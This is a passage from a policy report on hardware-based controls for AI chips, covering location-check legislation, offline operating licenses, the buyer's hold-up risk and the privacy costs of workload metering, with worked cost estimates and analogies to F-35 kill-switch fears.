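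A House committee had passed a version of the Act by March 2026, and in mid-November senators were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill. Senior figures in both parties want chip measures in the defense bill, including the Republican Tim Scott and the leader of the House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries. According to IANS, Jeffries said on November 30 that the bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China and other adversaries, though he was not speaking specifically about location checks.

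Chip makers have opposed the Act from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobbying group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports that they wanted a full technical review before any legislation. The Semiconductor Industry Association repeated its doubts about feasibility in March 2026. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include both makers and large buyers of AI chips, has also objected. It and the Semiconductor Industry Association predict that American companies would lose foreign customers.

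The dispute over feasibility was partly about the deadline. The Act as introduced gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply, while a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. Supporters replied that no redesign was needed, because the chips already contain the cryptographic keys that a location check needs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. Transformer, which reported both sides, disclosed that one of the experts it quoted works for an organization that funds its publisher.

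The prediction about customers is harder to assess, but it matters more for this report. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that a lack of trust among overseas customers could threaten its market share. If foreign governments distrust tracked chips, they may encourage their companies to buy from Huawei. China questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, partly because of the tracking bill. But the checks are meant to keep chips out of China, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a Norwegian or Indian neocloud would respond.

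According to Transformer, Huawei was still far behind its American competitors in both quality and quantity in 2025, so buyers were unlikely to abandon American chips suddenly. A gradual shift is more plausible, with buyers continuing to buy American chips while they need them and investing in alternatives for later. The trade associations could therefore be right about the long run even if no customers leave in the first year.

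The Commerce Department would choose the location-checking mechanism, which nobody has yet specified. A buyer who would hardly notice having to make a declaration might object strongly to sending a stream of data about its servers. Until the mechanism is known, an industry association can't have a well-founded estimate of how many customers the law would drive away.

Chip makers have a commercial reason to oppose a mandate, which would bring them compliance costs and perhaps lost orders. Effective enforcement against smuggling could also reduce sales, because Nvidia is paid for every one of its chips that is later smuggled, normally by a customer that looks legitimate. This matters less during a shortage, when another buyer would take the chip.

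In June 2026, six companies in the tracking business wrote to Congress to answer the chip industry's objections. Like the chip makers, who would face costs under a mandate, these companies have a financial interest, because a mandate would bring them customers. They are well placed to judge whether tracking can work, but their expertise doesn't help much in judging whether a foreign data center will buy a tracked chip.

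Representative Bill Foster said on November 12 that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course implement the measures. His account has become more believable since then, because less than three weeks later Nvidia was requiring its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, on chips already in the field. The tool may not meet whatever standard the Commerce Department would set, but its existence makes it hard to defend calling location checks in general "potentially infeasible."

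According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Their answer might have shown whether Nvidia was worried about its customers, its costs or the precedent.

In his written testimony for a Senate hearing on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a technology that Nvidia had already deployed to help detect and prevent smuggling, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. At the hearing, he also said that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence, according to a paraphrase in *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

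That remark is the most direct public statement by the market's leading supplier that some buyers may refuse a location check. It would be more useful if Huang had named a customer or a country, or given a reason. A government might not want an American agency auditing its computers, and a company might not want Nvidia to know how busy its chips are. Huang also had his own reasons to say it, which were to prepare senators for gaps in the tool's coverage and to warn them politely against making the tool compulsory everywhere.

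Nvidia may be unable to ask many owners to install the tool. Huang told the senators that he believed diversion happened further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers had built Nvidia's chips into systems and sold them on. He said of the final users that "obviously they're not my customers". Nvidia can attach conditions to the chips it allocates, but it needs the cooperation of the companies in between to reach an owner several sales away. Some owners may not have the tool simply because nobody required them to install it.

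Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would go beyond location checks. Advanced GPUs would need a license to operate and would have to pass a license check before they could connect.

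## What could a buyer lose under a license that must be renewed?

Foster's planned bill would allow an advanced chip to run only with a license, a much bigger demand than a location check. A buyer who accepts a license that must be renewed could lose the use of machines it has already paid for.

### From a signed file to a stopped chip

The researcher James Petrie has published the most concrete design for offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, described the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each license is a small file that gives a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip, and a license number. (A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, and AI chips tick more than a billion times a second.) A regulator signs the file with a private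 key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can recognize a genuine license without contacting anyone. The chip then works like this:

1. When it starts, it looks in its own memory for an unused license. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature is genuine.
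2. If it finds no valid license, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use that license again, and adds the allowance to a running balance.
4. While it runs, it subtracts clock cycles from the balance. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use. A chip that is switched on and waiting for a customer would therefore presumably use up its license too.

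O'Gara and colleagues describe the scheme more generally, as a license, a meter and a "throttling action". The meter could measure arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy use instead of clock cycles. The throttling action could stop the chip, slow it down, or restrict a single ability such as moving data to memory. They leave open who should issue the licenses and how much computing each should allow, and most of the buyer's risk depends on those two choices.

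Under Petrie's design, a buyer who switches a chip off also loses whatever remains of its current license. Each restart uses up a new license, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used ones. If a chip had 100 spare bits, used one per license and restarted every week, it would run out of room in about two years. Petrie also suggests having the chip request fresh authorization whenever it starts. That solves the memory problem, but the owner then needs the regulator's cooperation after every power cut.

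In 2024 Petrie thought that a proof of concept for firmware-based licensing would take about three months and a sturdier version six. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still classified hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. CNAS had estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Since Petrie's firmware version was supposed to take much less time, engineering difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the delay. Nvidia, the obvious company to build it, publicly rejects kill switches.

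### How an honest buyer could lose access

Buyers could lose the use of their chips if the license issuer fails. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a tougher design with thousands of small circuits spread across each chip, each of which must be authorized before its part of the chip will work. He notes that an attacker could stop licenses from arriving by cutting the network, or permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the signing key. The loss would be permanent because the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring. Under the 2024 firmware design, the manufacturer could in principle recover by issuing new firmware with a new key.

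Paperwork errors are probably a more frequent risk. A company with 10,000 chips and weekly licenses would need 520,000 valid files a year. Software can handle that, but if one file in 10,000 were late or wrong, a chip would stop about once a week. This would matter little to a company renting chips out singly, but much more to one running a single job on thousands of chips, because one stopped chip can interrupt all of them. Petrie also says that regulators could ask applicants about their purpose and location, which would add more paperwork that could be late.

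The rules could also change. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). President Trump had announced the change only five weeks earlier. This loosened the rules, but a government can tighten them just as quickly. When it tightens ordinary export licenses, buyers lose their next shipment but keep the chips they have. With operating licenses, it could apply the new rules to those chips too.

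Some proposals would have regulators deliberately stop harmless buyers. Petrie notes that if someone's AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, regulators could delay licenses "more broadly". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to halt very large training runs worldwide. Depending on how broadly regulators used that power, a buyer could lose access because of something another company did.

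A buyer that follows every rule could also lose its licenses if relations between governments worsen, as a Malaysian data center might in a trade dispute between Malaysia and the United States. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. He argues that many states would find it unacceptable for one party to hold so much leverage, and he rates the idea as politically "speculative" for that reason.

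Lastly, the issuer might be perfectly willing to renew, but only on new terms.

### Paying first and negotiating later

Economists call this last risk the hold-up problem. It arises when one party makes an investment that is only valuable if the other party keeps cooperating. Once the money is spent, the other party can ask for more.

Suppose a chip brings in $26,000 a year in rent, and power and staff cost $4,000 a year. The chip and its share of the building cost $50,000, or $10,000 a year over a five-year life. Before buying, the company expects a profit of $12,000 a year, so it would refuse any license terms that would cost it more than that. After buying, it can't get the $50,000 back by switching the chip off, and an idle chip earns nothing, so it is better off accepting any terms that cost less than $22,000 a year. The issuer can therefore demand up to $10,000 a year more per chip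 than it could before the purchase, which equals the yearly cost of the chip and building.

A buyer who sold the chip to escape onerous license terms would get less for it, because the next owner would need licenses from the same issuer.

A regulator might also set renewal terms that don't involve money, such as reports on what the chips compute, access for inspectors, or a promise to turn away certain tenants. Nvidia reportedly already requires neoclouds to disclose their customers before it allocates chips to them, but a neocloud can refuse and keep running the chips it has. With renewable licenses, the licensor could make the same disclosure a condition of keeping those chips running.

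In a mild example from his 2024 paper, Petrie suggests that if governments can't compel owners of existing chips to install the licensing firmware, they could make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases or of keeping the warranty. The firmware would also block any return to an earlier version, so an owner who agreed could not later undo the installation.

Nvidia would lose sales if it used renewals to extract concessions from its customers, at least once they could buy chips elsewhere. A regulator doesn't sell chips, so it has less to lose from this kind of hold-up. Petrie recommends that regulators decide on licenses because manufacturers might be reluctant to refuse one, for example to avoid bad publicity. That reluctance protects buyers, so having regulators decide would make enforcement more credible but also make hold-up more likely.

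*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general rules, which a chip enforces automatically and identically for all owners, from licenses that an authority can grant or refuse case by case. Under general rules, an issuer can't easily single out one buyer, but it could still impose worse terms on all of them.

### What an idle month costs

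A neocloud that rents out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each loses $720,000 for every day that all of them are idle. A 30-day outage costs it $21.6 million. If the chance of such an outage is 1% a year, the expected loss is $216,000 a year, or 0.08% of the $263 million the chips would earn annually if they were always rented.

The average loss over five years is about $108 per chip. By this estimate, a discount of that size should be enough to persuade the company to accept offline licensing. Its aversion would reach 3% of rental value only if it expected a 30-day stop in more than one year out of three.

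The calculation leaves out customers who never come back. Suppose the neocloud takes six months after the stop to rent out all its chips again, and on average half of them are unrented during that time. That adds 90 days of lost rent and brings the total loss to $86 million. The average annual loss rises to $864,000, which is still only 0.33% of rental value.

Buyers may still have good reasons to object strongly, partly because the loss would come all at once. If the neocloud makes a 10% profit and its costs continue during the stop, one idle month would wipe out about four-fifths of a year's profit. If it also has large loan payments due that month, it could go bankrupt. A company in that position would sensibly pay far more than the average loss to avoid the risk.

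Governments are most likely to withhold licenses during a crisis, when the buyer may most need its computers. Renting replacements would be hard, because an issuer that stopped one company's chips for political reasons might well have stopped other companies' chips nearby. The losses would also be difficult to insure, because a single refusal to renew could produce claims from every data center in a country at once, and insurers would have no record of past refusals to help them set a price.

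The 1% is only a guess, because there is no record to base it on. A buyer in Norway might think the chance is 1 in 1,000, and one in a country that is quarreling with Washington might think it is 1 in 5. Neither estimate is obviously unreasonable. At 1 in 5, the average loss rises to 1.6% of rental value, before counting the other harms. People who disagree about how much buyers should mind offline licensing may therefore mostly disagree about how far to trust the issuer.

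Rental value also understates the loss for some owners. An air force that lost its computers during a war would suffer more harm than their rental value of $3 an hour reflects.

### Fighter jets that someone might switch off

No buyer has yet had to decide whether to accept a design like Petrie's, but governments have faced a similar question about weapons. Many allied countries fly the F-35, an American fighter jet. In early March 2025, amid tension between Washington and its allies, a rumor spread that the United States could disable exported F-35s with a kill switch.

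TWZ's *You Don't Need a Kill Switch to Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that the Swiss defense ministry said on March 7 that nobody could block its F-35s from outside, and that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, issued its own denial the next day. The Pentagon's F-35 office said on March 18, "There is no kill switch." By then, according to Breaking Defense (2025), two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering which fighters to buy.

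TWZ found no evidence of a switch either, but the title of its article suggests that the United States may not need one. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe and Canada are eyeing alternatives to American-made fighter jets* (2025) explains that the jets depend on constant upgrades, which the United States controls. If relations soured and the upgrades came late, a whole fleet could become inoperable. A buyer whose offline license wasn't renewed would be in a similar position, with a machine that lacks something it needs from abroad.

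The buyers responded differently. Portugal's defense minister cited the American stance on NATO as a reason to rethink replacing 28 older jets with F-35s, and Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a review of his country's plan to buy 88, according to OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025). Spain went furthest, deciding against the F-35 in August 2025 and choosing the European-made Eurofighter for now and a planned European system, FCAS, for later, according to Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS* (2025).

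Fortune (2025) reported in the same month that other countries had recently ordered more jets, with Britain adding 12, Belgium 11 and Denmark at least 10, according to Lockheed.

More than a year later, most of the hesitant buyers had not left. In October 2026, Portugal was still weighing its options while Washington pressed it to choose the F-35 (Newdick, 2026, *U.S. Makes F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement*). Canada had committed to only 16 of its 88 jets and had set no deadline for deciding on the rest (Buckby, 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*). Its first two jets arrived that month, and the defense minister said the review would continue (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*). In November, the Pentagon publicly rebuked Canada over its military spending and the review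 (ABC News, 2026, *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending and the F-35 fighter jet*), which probably did not ease Canadian worries about depending on Washington.

The alternatives to the F-35 also got worse. Spain had avoided depending on the F-35 by relying partly on the new fighter at the center of FCAS, which it was developing with Germany and France. Janes reported in June 2026 that the fighter project had collapsed. Germany's defense minister then listed buying more F-35s among his country's options, although its existing order for 35 had been in doubt in March 2025.

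Britain, Belgium and Denmark already had F-35s on order, while Spain, which had none, decided not to buy any. That pattern fits the hold-up problem, since a country that has already paid for pilots, hangars and spare parts loses more by leaving. But these are only a few countries, and they were also weighing tariffs, domestic jobs and the future of NATO, among other things, so it would be a mistake to attribute any one decision to the kill switch rumor.

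The case suggests that fear of a cutoff can affect buyers even when the supplier denies that any switch exists. A seller of chips with offline licensing could not deny it, because the system is designed to let the issuer withhold a license, so buyers could react more strongly. But an air force may fly a jet for decades, while a data center might replace its chips after about five years, so a chip buyer has to trust the issuer for a much shorter time. Most chip buyers are also companies that won't need the chips to fight a war.

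### A court leaves Microsoft

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

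The court decided to leave within months because one person had reportedly lost service. But it is an unusual customer. The United States had sanctioned the court's officials, so the court had much more reason to expect a cutoff than an ordinary company would. It could also switch fairly cheaply, because the replacement software runs on ordinary computers and staff can move to it in stages.

A data center that wanted to stop depending on its license issuer would have to replace its chips, and good ones are scarce. Chip buyers therefore have to decide before they pay, whereas software customers can wait for a scare before they switch. Chip buyers' aversion to offline licensing would mainly affect their next orders.

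### Longer licenses and spare ones

The simplest remedy is to make each license last longer. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes licenses valid for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licenses by satellite link or on a physical storage device. A buyer would probably want months. If licenses lasted 90 days and the issuer renewed them every 30, a chip would always have at least 60 days left on its license when a failure began. The neocloud would then avoid the entire $21.6 million loss from the 30-day failure.

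How much a longer license weakens enforcement depends on what the enforcement is for. A smuggled chip with a fresh 90-day license could earn about $6,500 at $3 an hour before it stopped working. If the chip cost $40,000, the buyer would need about 18 months of use to recover that, so even a one-year license might make the purchase unprofitable. A customer in China who can't get such chips legally, however, might value each hour at much more than $3. For an emergency stop on dangerous training, 90 days is a serious concession, because a developer could finish many training runs in that time.

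Spare licenses have a similar effect. Petrie's 2024 design lets a chip store several licenses so that it can load the next one without interruption. But owners might hoard them to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie would require signed proof that a chip has used its old licenses before it gets more, which would be a form of workload metering.

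His 2025 design prevents owners from storing licenses for later use. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a license made for that number, and its allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. An owner could build up a large allowance while the chip was running and lose all of it in a blackout. If the issuer was unreachable that day, the machines would stay off. The design makes hoarding very hard, but it exposes buyers with unreliable electricity to these losses.

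Neither remedy protects the buyer much against hold-up or a political quarrel. The buyer gets more notice, which helps if it can find other chips in the meantime, but it still needs the same issuer to renew the license when it runs out.

### More than one issuer

Independent issuers could help with that, depending on how many must agree. Petrie and colleagues mention a system in which a license from any one of several governments is enough, and another in which all of them, or a majority, must sign.

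A license might have three issuers, each with an independent 1% chance of being unable or unwilling to renew it at a given time. If any one signature is enough, the buyer cannot renew only when all three fail, which happens one time in a million. If two of the three must sign, the chance of failure is about 0.03%. If all three must sign, it is nearly 3%, almost three times the risk with a single issuer.

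| Signatures needed | Chance that the buyer gets no license | What a smuggler needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | One lax or corrupt issuer |
| Two of three | 0.03% | Two |
| All three | 3% | Three |

Buyers and enforcers want opposite rules on how many regulators must sign a license. Buyers are safest when one signature is enough, but the system is then only as strict as its most lenient regulator, and an emergency stop fails if any regulator keeps signing. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief who stole one regulator's key could not forge licenses. A majority rule looks like a reasonable compromise.

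However, the numbers apply only if the issuers are independent. If the three were the United States, Britain and Australia, a buyer on bad terms with one might be on bad terms with all of them. A worried buyer would want an issuer that the US government could not influence, but the US government has little reason to accept one. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how governments would share the power to disable chips.

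### Slowing down instead of stopping

Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organization, in which a chip without a license would run at 1% of its normal performance instead of shutting down. The neocloud's 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100, and it would lose $712,800 of its $720,000 a day, or all of it if nobody wanted to rent such slow chips. That is hardly better than a shutdown, although the owner might be able to save its data and keep a few essential services running.

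A milder limit would help the buyer more, but it would also help the smuggler. At 50% speed, two smuggled chips do roughly the work of one legal chip, so the limit effectively doubles the price, which some smugglers' customers would still pay.

How much a limit hurts also depends on the job. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that equipment using SpaceX's military satellite service lost its connection above about 160 km an hour, according to *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026), a commentary that draws on Associated Press and CBS reporting. Who ordered the restriction is in dispute. The service still worked for slower equipment, but it was useless for drones that had to catch Russian aircraft flying much faster than the limit. Similarly, chips running at half speed could be useless to a company that must answer its customers' requests within a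 second.

### A "bill of rights" for chips

Petrie and colleagues propose a more precise version of partial access. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could check what the chip is doing and enforce rules about it. If an owner's license expired, the chip would fall back to a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that nobody could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights.

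The baseline could cover two kinds of computing. One is any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, if the second processor can confirm that the group has only a slow connection to the outside. The other is specific work that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards on, or a common scientific simulation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities signed most popular models, chips that only run existing models might not need an operating license.

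This baseline would spare some buyers most of the loss. If 8,000 of the neocloud's 10,000 chips were running approved models when its licenses lapsed, it would lose $144,000 a day rather than $720,000. A company that trains new models on all of its chips would benefit little. The baseline would also limit hold-up, because the issuer could threaten only the part of the business that needs a license.

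But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that authorities could not reliably fix a loophole in the permanent baseline later, because they could not force owners to accept the correction. An approved model may also prove dangerous after its approval has become irrevocable. And a smuggled chip would have the same permanent rights as a legal one. Since running existing models is a large and profitable use of AI chips, a generous baseline would leave smugglers with a valuable product.

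A regulator mainly concerned about dangerous training could therefore offer a generous baseline and keep licenses for training short, while one mainly concerned about smuggling would do better to offer long licenses and almost no baseline. A government that wanted a single license to serve both purposes could offer worried buyers much less.

The baseline is also the remedy furthest from being available. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, reports that an early prototype of the enclosure system was demonstrated successfully in November 2024, but that the technology was not ready for deployment and no projects were still active. Even a finished version might not free buyers from renewals. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the owner failed to install it. Unless the baseline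 survived a missed update, the buyer would still depend on someone else to keep sending updates.

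## What does workload metering expose?

A workload meter sends a report to somebody else, whereas an offline license can keep its count of computation on the chip. A buyer's objection to metering should therefore depend mostly on what the report contains. The report could be a single "no" once a year, or it could include enough detail to check how a company trained its latest model.

### Five kinds of report

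The smallest report is a yes or no on whether a total has passed a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. A chip could keep a running count in its trusted execution environment and sign only the yes or no.

A larger report gives the total itself. Ansari describes three ways to build a meter that keeps this total. Petrie's small security blocks, designed for licensing, could do it, and so could the second processor that he and his colleagues propose. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters on Nvidia's H100, which already track arithmetic, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the easiest to cheat. Privacy also depends on what the meter counts, since counting clock cycles mainly reveals how long the chip was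 switched on, while counting arithmetic reveals how much computing it did.

The other reports are readings of a chip's activity over time, a label for the type of work (such as training a model or serving one to users), and records that let an inspector check a particular training run.

| What leaves the buyer's site | What it can give away | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no about a threshold | Whether the owner works at a very large scale | Requires R&D |
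| Total operations | The approximate scale of a project | Requires R&D |
| Activity over time | Busy and idle periods, and often the type of work | Deployable, using cloud records and power meters |
| Type of workload | Whether the owner is training a model | Deployable if customers cooperate |
| Records of a training run | Data, methods and the model, if the protections fail | Requires R&D |

The two reports that disclose the least are not ready, while activity readings are available now, so a government in a hurry might choose a more intrusive meter than it needs. Waiting for a less intrusive one could take the years of development that CNAS estimated, plus another four years that Ansari cites for enough of the new chips to come into use.

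### What a rival could learn from a total

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. That is the speed that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used for an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of their maximum. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations

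A rival who saw this number could compare it with published models. Shavit lists 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 2.56 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, so the unannounced model would have taken about 30 times as much computation as GPT-3 and four times as much as PaLM. He also cites a projection from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper that 9.9 × 10^24 operations would train a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) if the developer followed Chinchilla's recipe. The rival could use this projection to guess the model's size. If the report is dated, they could also guess when the model might come out.

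The guess could easily be wrong, because the company might have used the 10^25 operations to run 50 failed experiments, answer customers' questions, or train a smaller model for longer. A breakdown by chip would help the rival a lot, because 10,000 chips with nearly identical totals for the same 30 days were probably all working on one job.

A yes-or-no report with a threshold of 10^26 would have hidden all this, because at the same pace the company would need more than nine months to reach the threshold. But a regulator that asked every month could estimate the running total from the first "yes", which would mean the total had passed 10^26 within the past month.

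### Activity readings reveal the type of work

A buyer might willingly share readings of power and temperature because they contain no code, data or models. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much such readings reveal. They took nine routine measurements once a second, including how busy a GPU was, its power draw, its memory use and its traffic with the rest of the server. After 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It did almost as well with only five seconds of readings.

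The measurements that Rahman and Tajdari call "privacy-preserving" do keep the content of the work private, but they wouldn't protect a company that wants to hide that it is training a model. If the readings are this frequent, a buyer who agrees to share activity is in effect agreeing to share the type of work too. Hourly averages would reveal less, but a month of steady, near-maximum load would still suggest training.

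Cloud companies can attempt the same classification with data they already hold for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites software that recognized AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but cautions that this accuracy may not hold for the most advanced systems in a working data center.

Honest buyers could lose some privacy when the software makes mistakes. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, it misclassified about 3% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, a company that only serves models and runs 1,000 jobs a month would have about 30 wrongly flagged, and it might have to clear itself by showing somebody what they were.

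Measuring a chip's electricity supply reveals much of the same information, even if the chip itself reports nothing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief change in power draw during each step, when the chip updates the model.

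A power meter for a whole building might be enough to reveal AI training. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate, using only two meter readings a second. The pace of the rhythm varies with the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and the hardware, but it is only weak evidence about each of these because many combinations would produce the same pace.

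Network traffic can reveal how a developer divides a model among its chips because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, different ways of splitting the work produce different patterns of communication. Much finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. A careful buyer would want to know what prevents a meter from collecting that much detail, which no regulator needs.

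A buyer can't avoid all of this exposure by choosing an ungoverned chip, because every chip draws power that a spy could measure. But the spy would need access to the cable or the building's supply, while anyone who obtains a meter's log can read it without being on site. The evasion methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested disguise the work but slowed training by 28% to 69%, and an honest company that used them to protect its privacy would look the same as one that was cheating.

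Another kind of power check needs no examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU doing its declared work and then looked for anything different. His system caught all 188 training episodes he hid among declared work, typically within three seconds. But the verifier must first record each kind of declared work on the buyer's own hardware. When Kimpson left one kind out, the system flagged it every time. A company checked this way would have to tell the verifier whenever it started a new kind of work.

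### Shavit's records for inspectors

Shavit's proposal would let inspectors establish much more, including how much computation a model took and what data went into it, while trying to disclose very little. It works like this:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot, which is a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The chip either keeps the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
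3. The owner keeps a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and saved versions of the model from along the way.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read their hashes. For each one, the owner supplies hashes of the matching transcript.
5. The owner loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a group of disconnected computers that both sides trust. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, and then tests whether the run followed the rules.

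If all goes well, the inspectors leave with a verdict and some hashes, and never see the model or the data.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips to find a large run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 operations. At full speed, the run would occupy about 3,800 chips for 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of saving at least one during it. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and inspectors would need to examine about 63 chips to have a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit puts the number at 771 chips a year, less than 1% of the company's stock.

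Smaller runs are much harder to find. To catch one the size of GPT-3's at the same company, inspectors would need to examine 24,300 chips a year. The burden on buyers therefore depends heavily on how small a run the regulator wants to detect.

Metering burdens the owner even when there are few inspections. Inspectors can't tell from a fragment of a model whether it came from a large run, so the owner must keep transcripts of small runs too. Each saved version of a model may take up terabytes. If the chip sends its hashes to a server, it can't resume until the server acknowledges them, so a network failure could stop an honest buyer's work.

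The main unsolved problem is detecting forged transcripts. Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a provably secure and efficient way to do this, and three years later Ansari still rated this kind of verification as requiring R&D.

### Who would be harmed

An AI developer has the most to lose from reports about scale and timing. Rivals could use them to copy a promising approach sooner or bring forward a competing launch. O'Gara and colleagues worry that even the fear of leaks could make developers rush, since they would expect to have less time to profit from their secrets.

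A neocloud that metered its workloads would expose its tenants' activities as well as its own. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, says many cloud companies have contracts that restrict their access to customers' data. A neocloud that had promised its tenants confidentiality might have to renegotiate before switching on a meter. Metering could also reveal the neocloud's own commercial secrets. For example, a tenant who learned that 30% of the neocloud's chips were idle could demand a lower rent.

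A total count of operations is nearly harmless to a hospital or a bank, because nobody can work out a patient's diagnosis from it. A training transcript is riskier, because if a hospital trained a model on patients' files, the transcript would include those files. If a patient later had a right to have her file deleted, the hospital could not delete it and keep the transcript intact.

For a military or intelligence agency, even total computing use may be secret. A sudden jump could reveal a new program or preparations for an operation. O'Gara and colleagues point out that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and a meter gives spies one more thing to attack.

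### Records outlast the promise to protect them

A buyer may trust the first recipient of its data and still worry about who will get it later. According to BSA, when a cloud company holds the records, American law lets a government body obtain basic details about a customer with certain kinds of subpoena. The government body needs a court order for other records that don't show the content of communications, and a warrant for the content itself. BSA thought that obtaining the size and dates of a training run would require at least a court order. That protects customers from casual requests, but an investigator could still get the records by obtaining an order. A foreign company that trusts Nvidia therefore still has to consider what an American court could order Nvidia to hand over.

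A meter's log could be stolen as well as obtained by court order. BSA warned that keeping information longer than necessary makes its holder a target, and asked the government to cut a proposed two-year retention period for customer records to 90 days. Applied to a meter's log, the shorter limit would leave about an eighth as much history to steal.

### What the industry told Washington

The best public evidence about attitudes to such disclosure comes from two American proposals in 2024. In January, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal drew 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some warned that well-meaning developers would move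 to foreign clouds, though Akin links that warning to the identity checks.

SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud companies, said that when a customer trains a model, the cloud company can normally see only how much computing the customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. It said customers would probably refuse to share more about their models because they consider the information "extremely sensitive and confidential". It predicted that some would move to foreign clouds or to their own hardware. Moving to their own hardware would help them avoid a cloud company's reports, but they would need ungoverned chips to avoid a meter built into the chip.

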